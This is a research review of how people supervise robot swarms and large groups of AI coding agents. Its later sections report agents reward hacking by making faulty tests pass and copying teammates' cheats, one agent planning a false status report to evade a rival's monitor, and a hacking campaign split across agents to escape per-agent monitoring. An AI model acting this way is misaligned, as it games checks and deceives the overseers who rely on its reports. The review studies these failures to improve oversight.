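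In *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026), a person shapes a group of 16 small robots by hand, as if it were a fluid. The robots fill the outline of the hand. An open hand makes the group soft enough to flow around obstacles, and a closed hand makes it stiff enough to push things. In virtual reality, 17 people tried to push an object aside and bring every robot through a gap. All 17 succeeded with the fluid method, compared with eight when each robot followed a joint of the hand. Average workload was 30 points with the fluid method and 63 with the joint method.

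The robots turn blue when soft and red when stiff. The color shows which setting the person chose, but a red group could still be breaking apart. Participants could see whether it was, because all 16 robots were in front of them. They reported a stronger sense that they were causing the robots' movements, but a remote supervisor could feel the same about a swarm that had stopped responding.

*Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) replaced a handheld transmitter with upper-body movements. Fourteen people finished 19.4% faster, but with more physical effort. The study detected no difference in accuracy, in how well the swarm stayed together, or in total workload.

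In *Auto-HSI* (2026), a language model writes the code for a control method when the operator asks for one, such as one for gathering six robots into a circle and then changing its size. The operator in the demonstration could see all the robots from above. According to the project's plans for future work, operators in the field are very unlikely to have this view, and ways to report the swarm's state to them still need to be developed.

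## Do supervisors understand swarms well enough to intervene at the right time?

To intervene at the right time, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether the swarm will correct it without help. Nagavalli and colleagues tested this timing for a change of formation, but nobody appears to have tested it in a full mission. Studies of longer or more realistic missions instead measure workload, trust and task results, which can all be good even when the supervisor misunderstands the swarm.

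### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest field evidence comes from OFFSET, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on its final exercise, in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team sent ground robots and small drones into a mock town on an army base to gather information and secure a target. Simulated enemies and explosives could disable a vehicle.

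The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could turn, enlarge or move the model. Vehicles with the same task had the same color and could be directed as a group. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route. Other panels showed how many vehicles were available, which tasks were under way and where the hazards were. Sounds marked important events, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

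The commander gave orders as plays (the team called them tactics), such as watching a building, forming a cordon or exploring indoors. For each play, the commander could name the vehicles or let a central program choose suitable ones nearby. The team also prepared a plan for each mission that grouped many plays into phases, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. This makes the system closer to a centrally planned fleet than to a swarm in the strict sense.

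Adams and colleagues measured only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Four of the 12 measured shifts used simulated vehicles alone, because of rain. These are four of the other eight:

| Shift | Commander measured | Vehicles available | Workload estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 14 | First | About 90 physical, plus simulated ones | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
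| November 16 | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| November 17, midday | Second | 81 physical, up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| November 18, afternoon | First, with the second also commanding | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

The "100 robots" in the title include simulated ones. On November 16, the commander launched 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles. Two people shared the work in the shift with 140 physical vehicles.

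### When the commanders were overloaded

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into an overall score, with 60 or more counting as overload. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so for the visual part of the score the researchers used an average from a model of another task, supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and they filled the gaps with random values around its average reading.

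The score reached the overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles. The second commander had 263 of the 377 overload estimates, but with only two people, nobody can tell how much of this was due to the person and how much to the conditions.

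The overall overload rate was low, but some periods were difficult. On November 16, when important visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The highest score of the exercise came as the commander tried to find out which vehicles were stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action. A later overload lasted more than three and a half minutes while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Working out the swarm's state was therefore some of the hardest work. A running count of vehicles by their reason for stopping or returning might have reduced it.

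The visitors also led the commander to give orders sooner than usual to keep the swarm moving. Vehicles that launch together often block one another's paths, and the commander usually waits for them to clear the jam themselves. Adams and colleagues attribute the overload in the first five minutes to the earlier orders and to launching more vehicles. They did not test whether the vehicles would have cleared the jam as quickly without help.

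### Low workload is not understanding

Adams and colleagues asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue, but did not test what they knew about the swarm. Low workload and stress do not show that a commander understands the swarm, because a person with nothing to do can be calm while having no idea what it is doing. On the afternoon of November 18, the commanders lost contact with the vehicles at about 2:35. Five minutes later, the first commander reported low stress and had a workload score of 34, the lowest of the ten scores that afternoon from times when the researchers also asked for a rating.

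The same commander recalled another period when reports arrived at least half a minute late and the team kept assigning tasks anyway: "We were flying blind." *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes the general problem that giving a swarm more autonomy can reduce both the operator's workload and their awareness of the situation. Low workload may therefore mean either that the automation is working well or that the operator has lost track of it.

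A commander may also know what to do but be unable to do it. On November 17, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, the commander started the mission plan at 1:31 p.m. Drones of an older model began falling almost immediately. Team members asked the commander to recall them, but the interface was receiving no reports, and the commander could not send orders until the reports resumed. The recall began at 1:37. The communication system caused the delay, so a better understanding of the swarm would not have shortened it.

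### Systems announced in 2025 and 2026

OFFSET was a research exercise. Public announcements since then have mostly been about demonstrations, trials and development, so they don't show how many drones one person supervises in regular service.

Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters send pictures of snowy forests to operators on the ground. The number of operators is unstated, so the ratio of drones to operators is unknown. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight tests of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator. In Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, an Israeli manufacturer says it has demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development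 of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) describes US software for one operator to control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is weak evidence about an American program.

Of these, only the Swedish demonstration gives some idea of what operators see, which is live video. The OFFSET team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Video can help someone examine a place, but ten feeds do not show whether the swarm has split or what it will do next.

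### More information, more work and less trust

If supervisors lose track of a swarm, designers may want to show them more information. Walker tested this idea with 22 people who searched for hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. Confirming a target took one robot 20 seconds and five robots four seconds, so keeping the swarm together helped. Participants could set a heading for the swarm, or gather the robots if they drifted apart.

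One group saw the robots, the obstacles and the number of targets found. The other group also saw lines between robots that could communicate, and a graph beside the map showing how large an area the swarm had occupied and when it had found targets over the last 60 seconds. Everyone completed three five-minute trials. At five moments in each of the last two trials, the robots' tendency to align with one another dropped by 40%, a change meant to imitate faulty sensors or motors.

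| Measure | Group with extra information | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | No significant difference | 0.104 |
| Targets seen, including unconfirmed ones | More, but not significantly | 0.062 |
| Area explored | More, but not significantly | 0.097 |
| Trust reported during the trials | No significant difference | 0.123 |
| Trust in questionnaires after the trials | Lower | 0.004 |
| Workload | Higher | Below 0.001 |

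Walker writes in the concluding chapter that the extra elements led to poorer performance, but the results don't support this. The group with more information tended to see more targets and cover more ground, and an experiment with 22 people could easily miss a real benefit. The p-values for trust and workload also probably overstate the evidence, because the tests appear to count repeated trials by the same person as separate observations.

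Lower trust could be a good result if the display had helped people recognize an unreliable swarm. Trust should then have fallen when the robots were failing, but the trust participants reported during the trials did not differ significantly between trials with and without failures. The number of targets they found did not differ significantly either, so the failures may have been too mild to matter. The trials with failures also came later, when participants had more practice.

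Participants trusted the swarm less when they could see its robots' headings varying more, and this variation accounted for about 19% of the differences in trust. In the last trial, participants rated their trust after every command. When they gave commands while distrusting the swarm, its robots were more spread out and their headings more varied. Participants may have given some of these commands while the swarm was still settling, when waiting can be better, but Walker did not test what would have happened if they had waited.

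Many participants called the extra information unnecessary or distracting. Walker suggests drawing such information on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that widens as the headings diverge. That might work better than a graph at the side, but the experiment added the graph and the lines together, so it can't show which caused the problem.

### When the swarm changes size

A supervisor's workload may also depend on how large the swarm was a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocking drones in four colors. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Swarms ranged from 4 to 20 drones in one study, changing by at most two between clips, and from 8 to 24 in the other, changing by up to 16.

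After a small decrease in swarm size, people generally rated their workload the same or higher than when the size had stayed the same. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret the first pattern as lingering strain from the larger swarm, and the second as people adjusting gradually to a growing one. Both patterns disappeared when the size changed by eight or more.

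A simpler explanation is that people may repeat their previous rating when the number of drones changes only slightly. Someone who gives a clip of 18 drones a 5 may also give the next clip, of 16, a 5 because two drones make little noticeable difference. This habit would make ratings look too high after small decreases and too low after small increases, but not after large changes. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests, so the patterns could also be partly chance.

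The accuracy results may matter more. Small changes in size made little difference, but people did worse after increases of eight or more and better after decreases of eight or more. If this holds in real missions, the rescue supervisor may be more likely to miss something just after a large group of drones regains contact. Still, the task only tested whether people noticed a missing drone, not whether they could decide if the loss called for action. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone.

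### Judging a swarm by the impression it makes

How capable or cooperative a swarm seems may also affect whether a supervisor leaves it alone. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) had 90 people watch teams of ten simulated robots find a hidden area and gather there. The teams differed in speed, the spacing between robots, and how long a robot shared the location with its neighbors before going there itself.

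Observers rated teams as warmer, meaning more friendly and cooperative, when robots shared the location for longer. They rated teams as more competent when the robots kept farther apart. The robots' speed had no significant effect on either rating. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived competence was associated with a rise of 0.92 in preference for the team, compared with 0.74 for perceived warmth and only 0.12 for how quickly the team finished.

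The gap may be partly due to the method, because observers gave all three ratings for the same team, and a general liking for it could have raised them together. In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the ten robots. They still distinguished the warm and competent teams from the others, but Miyauchi and colleagues did not ask them which teams they preferred. Nobody in either study had to decide whether to intervene, but the results suggest a risk that a supervisor will leave a slow swarm alone for too long because its robots spread out and appear to help one another.

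### Steering through a helper robot

Another approach is to reduce how much the person has to work out. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) addresses groups that don't take orders, such as birds near an airport. The person directs a helper robot, and the group moves away from it, as sheep move away from a dog.

In virtual reality, 24 people had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They tried two ways of controlling the helper. With one, they steered it with a joystick. With the other, they chose from commands to circle left, circle right, drive the group forward or stop. For the "drive" command, software sent the helper to this position:

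P = C − (R + d)u

Here C is the group's center, R is the distance from the center to the farthest agent, d is a safety margin, and u is an arrow of length one pointing from the center to the pen. If the farthest agent is 10 meters from the center and the margin is 5 meters, the helper goes to a point 15 meters behind the center. The software updates this point as the group moves.

People penned about 20 agents on average with the commands and 10 with the joystick, and they reported a lower workload with the commands (9.7 against 11.9 on a 21-point scale). Even so, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two methods. Yadav and colleagues think a combined method could help when a group splits unexpectedly.

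The commands handled geometry that joystick users had to work out themselves, so the higher score shows that people could control the group with less effort, but not that they understood it better. The software also had every agent's exact position. Even then, one straggler could shift the calculated center, so the researchers had the software ignore groups of fewer than three. If position reports were late or missing, the helper could end up in the wrong place, and the person would still need to notice and stop it.

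### When the supervisor is wrong

A supervisor who misunderstands a swarm can harm it by intervening, and one who can override all the robots becomes a single point of failure. Crandall and colleagues studied how to combine the operator's input with the swarm's own behavior so that the swarm remains fault-tolerant.

Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tried limiting the operator's influence in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*. This appears to be the experiment Roundtree and colleagues summarize, in which operators used beacons to attract robots to possible sites. In an early simulation, a program kept placing beacons at the best site, which was surrounded by traps. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons, which affected only robots that were already exploring, and at least 80% with strong beacons, which also called robots out of the hub.

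The researchers then wrote a limiter. When a beacon called robots out of the hub, the limiter let only one to five leave in that direction until others had returned from it. If the first robots never came back, no more would follow. When a simulated operator ignored all new information, the swarm chose the best site in 52% of runs with the limiter and in about a third without it. When the simulated operator learned from the robots' reports, the figures were 63% with the limiter and less than half without it.

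The limiter did not have this advantage when 36 real people used the system. Each completed three missions of up to 16 minutes with 100 robots, and the display was sometimes wrong about the sites. These are the numbers of missions in which the swarm chose the best site:

| Operator's influence | Correct display | Best site missing from display | Wrong site values | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
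| Up to eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon and the limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of simulated runs, so people seem to have helped under all three conditions. The level of influence had no significant effect overall, but its effect depended significantly on the quality of the information. With only 12 missions in each cell, the individual numbers are uncertain.

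People with eight beacons explored more and were more likely to check whether the display was right. This probably explains much of the difference from the simulations. Supervisors learn about a swarm by influencing it, so a limiter that makes a mistaken belief less harmful can also make that belief harder to correct.

Too much influence also caused problems. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people could prevent a decision by continually placing beacons. With eight beacons, the swarm failed to choose any site in seven of the 36 missions, compared with one when people had a single beacon and no limiter. With the limiter, the swarm failed to choose in six missions, and operators had too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

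### Keeping a person in charge

Hunt and colleagues note that safety-critical uses of swarms typically require a person for supervision, ethical judgment and high-level control. Limiting the operator's influence can conflict with this requirement. If the rescue service learns that a building is about to collapse, the supervisor must be able to withdraw every drone near it at once. In military use, a person responsible for an attack must be able to call it off, even if the swarm's own data support continuing.

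The OFFSET exercise shows that a person may know of a danger the software does not account for. The program that chose vehicles for each play did not distinguish physical vehicles from simulated ones. Adams and colleagues report that in one shift a commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. A limiter based on the swarm's reports would not have protected the crew either.

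Designers can reduce the conflict by setting different limits for different commands. The limiter in Ashcraft's experiment applied to commands that sent robots somewhere, which a mistaken operator could use to lose most of the swarm to traps. A designer could keep that limit but let the supervisor stop or recall the robots at any time. A recall can also do harm, for example by removing drones that are relaying messages for others, so the display should show what the swarm would lose in a recall.

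The supervisor could also be allowed to override the limit after seeing the reason for it, such as "five drones sent to this site have not returned". The person would then still make the decision, and would have the evidence to make it well. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest dividing authority differently, with the operator making the final choice of site. People spent most of each mission trying to get the swarm to agree, so they expect this change to save considerable time with little effect on the quality of the choices, but they did not test it with participants.

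## Which lessons carry over to people overseeing large populations of AI software agents?

An AI software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and work on a task for hours without step-by-step direction. Companies now run many of these agents at once, mostly to write software. Like the supervisor of the drones, the agents' supervisors have to notice when a group is going wrong and decide whether to step in. But almost nobody has tested swarm displays with them, so most lessons from robot swarms carry over only by analogy.

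### How people watch software agents in late 2026

Most developers supervise only a few agents at a time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*. The developers most commonly ran three coding sessions at once, and the most anyone reported was eight, although one developer also sent small jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research division worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

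The largest groups run with hardly any supervision. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which agents built a web browser for a week. Runs typically peaked at several hundred agents, and the system reached about 1,000 saved code changes an hour. Nobody intervened after the system started. The team logged every message and action with a timestamp and used AI to search the logs for patterns.

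Anthropic documents a screen called agent view for its coding tool, with one row per session and the sessions that need a person at the top. While a session works, its row shows text from its recent output. A small language model writes a new one-line summary at the end of each turn. The user gets a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails, and can open its latest message or the full conversation.

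Agents that a session starts by itself don't get their own rows. Anthropic describes a command that splits a large change among 5 to 30 such subagents, so five rows could represent 150 working agents. For runs controlled by a script, Anthropic provides a progress view that shows the number of agents in each phase, and the user can open a phase to see its agents. This view resembles the zoomable displays proposed for robot swarms.

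The developers in Long's interviews usually checked on an agent because it had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or taken longer than expected. They most often missed the questions and errors. All four signals concern a single agent, so a group could be going wrong without producing any of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that oversight starts when developers configure agents and plan the work, and that developers' oversight practices are improvised and still changing.

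### A test with 16 developers

Long and colleagues also built a monitoring tool, ParallelPilot, and tested it with 16 developers. The tool suggests which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each session, and shows all the agents on a dashboard. An agent's card blinks when the agent needs attention. Each participant had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six different tasks without it.

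| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was doing (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

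The first four differences were statistically significant, the fifth was borderline, and the last two were not. People felt much better informed, but it is unclear whether they felt more able to correct an agent. A dashboard can show that an agent is stuck, but the developer still has to read its code to work out what to tell it.

Participants rated their own awareness, and nobody paused the task to test what they knew. They did not have to review the code, so the extra tasks they completed may include poor work. The tool combined planning help with the dashboard, so the effects of the two can't be separated. With about three agents per person, the experiment is also weak evidence about supervising hundreds, which no published user study appears to have tested.

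### How software agents differ from robots

| | Robot swarm | Software agents | What this means for a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Usually go to the group | Can go to any one agent | A quick path from the summary to one agent is more useful |
| Records | A few numbers, often late | Full text logs | Reading time is the limit, not bandwidth |
| Goals | None stored in a robot | Written instructions for each agent | It can show each agent's task, but not what the group will produce |
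| Surroundings | A shared physical space | Shared files and messages | A map has to show who reads whose work |
| Roles | Mostly the same | Planners, workers, reviewers | Comparisons make sense only between agents with similar jobs |
| Errors in reports | Faulty sensors, lost messages | Also misleading text | It needs evidence of what agents did |

The right-hand column is inference, because these differences have not been tested in a display for large groups.

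Full logs are of limited use to supervisors because agents write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote at least 34 tokens, or pieces of words, a second, while an adult reads about five. Keeping up with 200 agents writing at that speed would take nearly 1,300 people. Supervisors therefore need software to summarize the logs, but the software can miss a lot. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, language models investigated a message board used by a large group of agents, and the best model covered at most 51% of the findings on the researchers' checklist.

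Agents may also write misleading text. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. One agent planned to have its version falsely report a rival's language in a status check, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. A display that relied on such status reports would repeat the false information. Records of which files changed and which commands ran are harder to fake, although these agents also disguised some of their programs.

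Many large agent groups have a central plan. Lin first gave agents equal roles and a shared file for coordination, but 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three because they kept waiting for access to the file. In the final design, a top planner divided the project among lower planners, which gave tasks to workers. An interface can show such a plan, as it can for a centrally controlled drone fleet. An early prototype by Anthropic is closer to a true swarm because it has no central planner, and each agent chooses a task and claims it in the shared code.

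A written plan doesn't prevent group behavior that nobody intended. In one of Lin's planned systems, many agents ran the same file-restoring command at once and interfered with one another.

### How cheating spread among 20,000 agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more serious group behavior, reward hacking, in which agents get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and preregistered (fixed in advance) the design and analysis of each. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of that total came from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

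Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

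In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software usually labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

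These are the main comparisons for what agents saw next:

| Setting | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| An accepted cheat, later reversed by an audit | 68% | 96% without the reversal |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
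| A new problem for a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty record |
| A chat warning from an honest agent, cheat accepted | 82% | 20% with the same warning, cheat unlabeled |

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. These figures appear to come from teams where cheating arose on its own, so the agents that saw cheats may also have had problems that made cheating more tempting. In a later experiment that controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is still large, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how often it cheats without an example.

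Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't show that Claude models in general resist copying. In an experiment by Hu and others, cited by Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents may learn how to cheat from the record, as well as what the group permits, because a rejected cheat still contains code that passes the test.

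### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw six neighbors' previous code, without labels. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. In some networks, the planted honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test.

Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. Without warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, it was 12% in that later round.

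At most six of the 191 unplanted agents in each network, or 3%, could see the planted cheat directly, so most of the first 11% must have started cheating for another reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The difference between 44% and 2% may therefore partly reflect neighbors who cheated for the same reason rather than because one copied the other. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

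The rise to 30% occurred only on the first of two problems. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one planted cheater does not always make cheating spread through a large group.

### What a group display could reveal

A reviewer who checks each submission separately could find nearly all the cheats in such a network and still miss how they are connected. Each cheat would look like one agent's failure, and rejecting it would leave the code where other agents could copy it. Spot checks would show even less, because a supervisor who checked ten agents per round would expect to find one cheat at first and three by the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

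A display of the whole group could show the number of cheating agents rising from about 21 to 57 of the 191 agents. It could also draw a link whenever one agent opened another's code, and compare agents that had seen a cheat with those that had not. The supervisor could see that cheating was spreading from several places and that removing one agent would not stop it. That would be a reason to repair the test, warn the whole team and remove the cheats from the shared record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

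The display would still need a way to detect cheating. Links alone could also mislead, because neighbors working on the same faulty test might cheat independently. Vaid's data show what such a display could contain, but nobody has tested whether it would help a supervisor act sooner.

Supervisors cannot find some harm by reviewing agents separately. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking campaign in which each agent received a harmless-looking part of a harmful job. To his knowledge, all current monitoring methods examine agents' records one at a time. A group display would have to connect the parts that belong to the same job.

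### Summary measures and forecasts

The reason for using summary measures also applies to software agents, and may be stronger for them because nobody can read all their logs. The measures themselves have to change, because agents that share no physical space have no average position.

Anthropic tried two replacement measures when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. One was the share of proposed code changes that the group merged into the common version. The other, called code sharing, measured how much agents worked on files that other agents had also written. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, agents worked on the same files but merged few changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 scored well on both measures.

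As with polarization and rotation in a robot swarm, neither number is enough by itself. A high merge rate can mean that agents are cooperating or avoiding one another. Even together, the two numbers did not measure the quality of the games, which were all bad.

High connectivity is a good sign in a robot swarm because the swarm is less likely to split, but it may be a warning sign among software agents because more links can also give a cheat more ways to spread. This is an analogy, since Vaid's networks differed in how their links were arranged, not in how many they had.

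Forecasts are only partly useful for software agents, which have no flight path to extrapolate and don't have to send reports over a weak radio link. But the situation still changes when a supervisor looks away for ten minutes, so an estimate of when each task will finish could help. Developers already make such estimates informally. For example, they checked when a software deployment that should have taken two or three minutes had passed ten.

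Forecasting the spread of a behavior is riskier. Cheating in Vaid's networks grew by about 40% a round on the first problem, so a forecast based on that rate would put cheating at 42% in the next round. On the second problem, a forecast using the same rate would have predicted an outbreak that never happened. Such forecasts would have to be checked against similar tasks, and nobody appears to have tested one with supervisors.

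### Alerts for unusual agents

Looking for outliers is probably less reliable for software agents than for robots, because copies of one model often make the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue, with 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117.

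Comparing agents with their neighbors can flag the wrong agent. When Vaid's record contained three accepted cheats, every agent using the main model cheated, so a single honest agent in that group would have been the outlier.

An alert system should therefore check agents against a rule or an independent test as well as against one another, and it should flag sudden similarity among them. The base-rate problem remains, and an alert may not change what people do. Long and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 100 developers worked with coding agents and 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning.

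### Views of agreement

Supervisors could use a count like the one in a quorum display to see how many software agents support an answer. But agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right if the agents started with the same information or copied one another.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favored the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

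A vote count would have made many of these wrong decisions look settled. A better display would show how many separate pieces of evidence support each option, and which facts only one agent has mentioned. It would still miss any fact that an agent never shared, unless the software could search the agents' private records. This design is based on an analogy with the robot displays, and Anthropic's experiment tested only the agents, not a display.

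### Waiting before intervening

Lin's experience suggests that some groups of software agents, like robot swarms that show neglect benevolence, can do better when people let them settle. When the system required every code change to be free of errors, work slowed sharply, and many agents rushed to fix the same fault. When it allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed small and steady. One major restructuring left the code badly broken, but the agents had it mostly working again within a few days. Lin did not compare different waiting times, so this is only an analogy to the robot experiments.

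Waiting is riskier when agents copy a fault instead of fixing it. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterward. Conflicts between agents don't always settle. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

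A supervisor therefore needs to know whether errors are holding steady or spreading. If 20 of 200 agents have failing code every hour, but a different 20 each time, the group is probably repairing its own mistakes. If the number rises from 20 to 30 to 45, and the newly failing agents had read code from those that failed earlier, the supervisor should probably step in at once.
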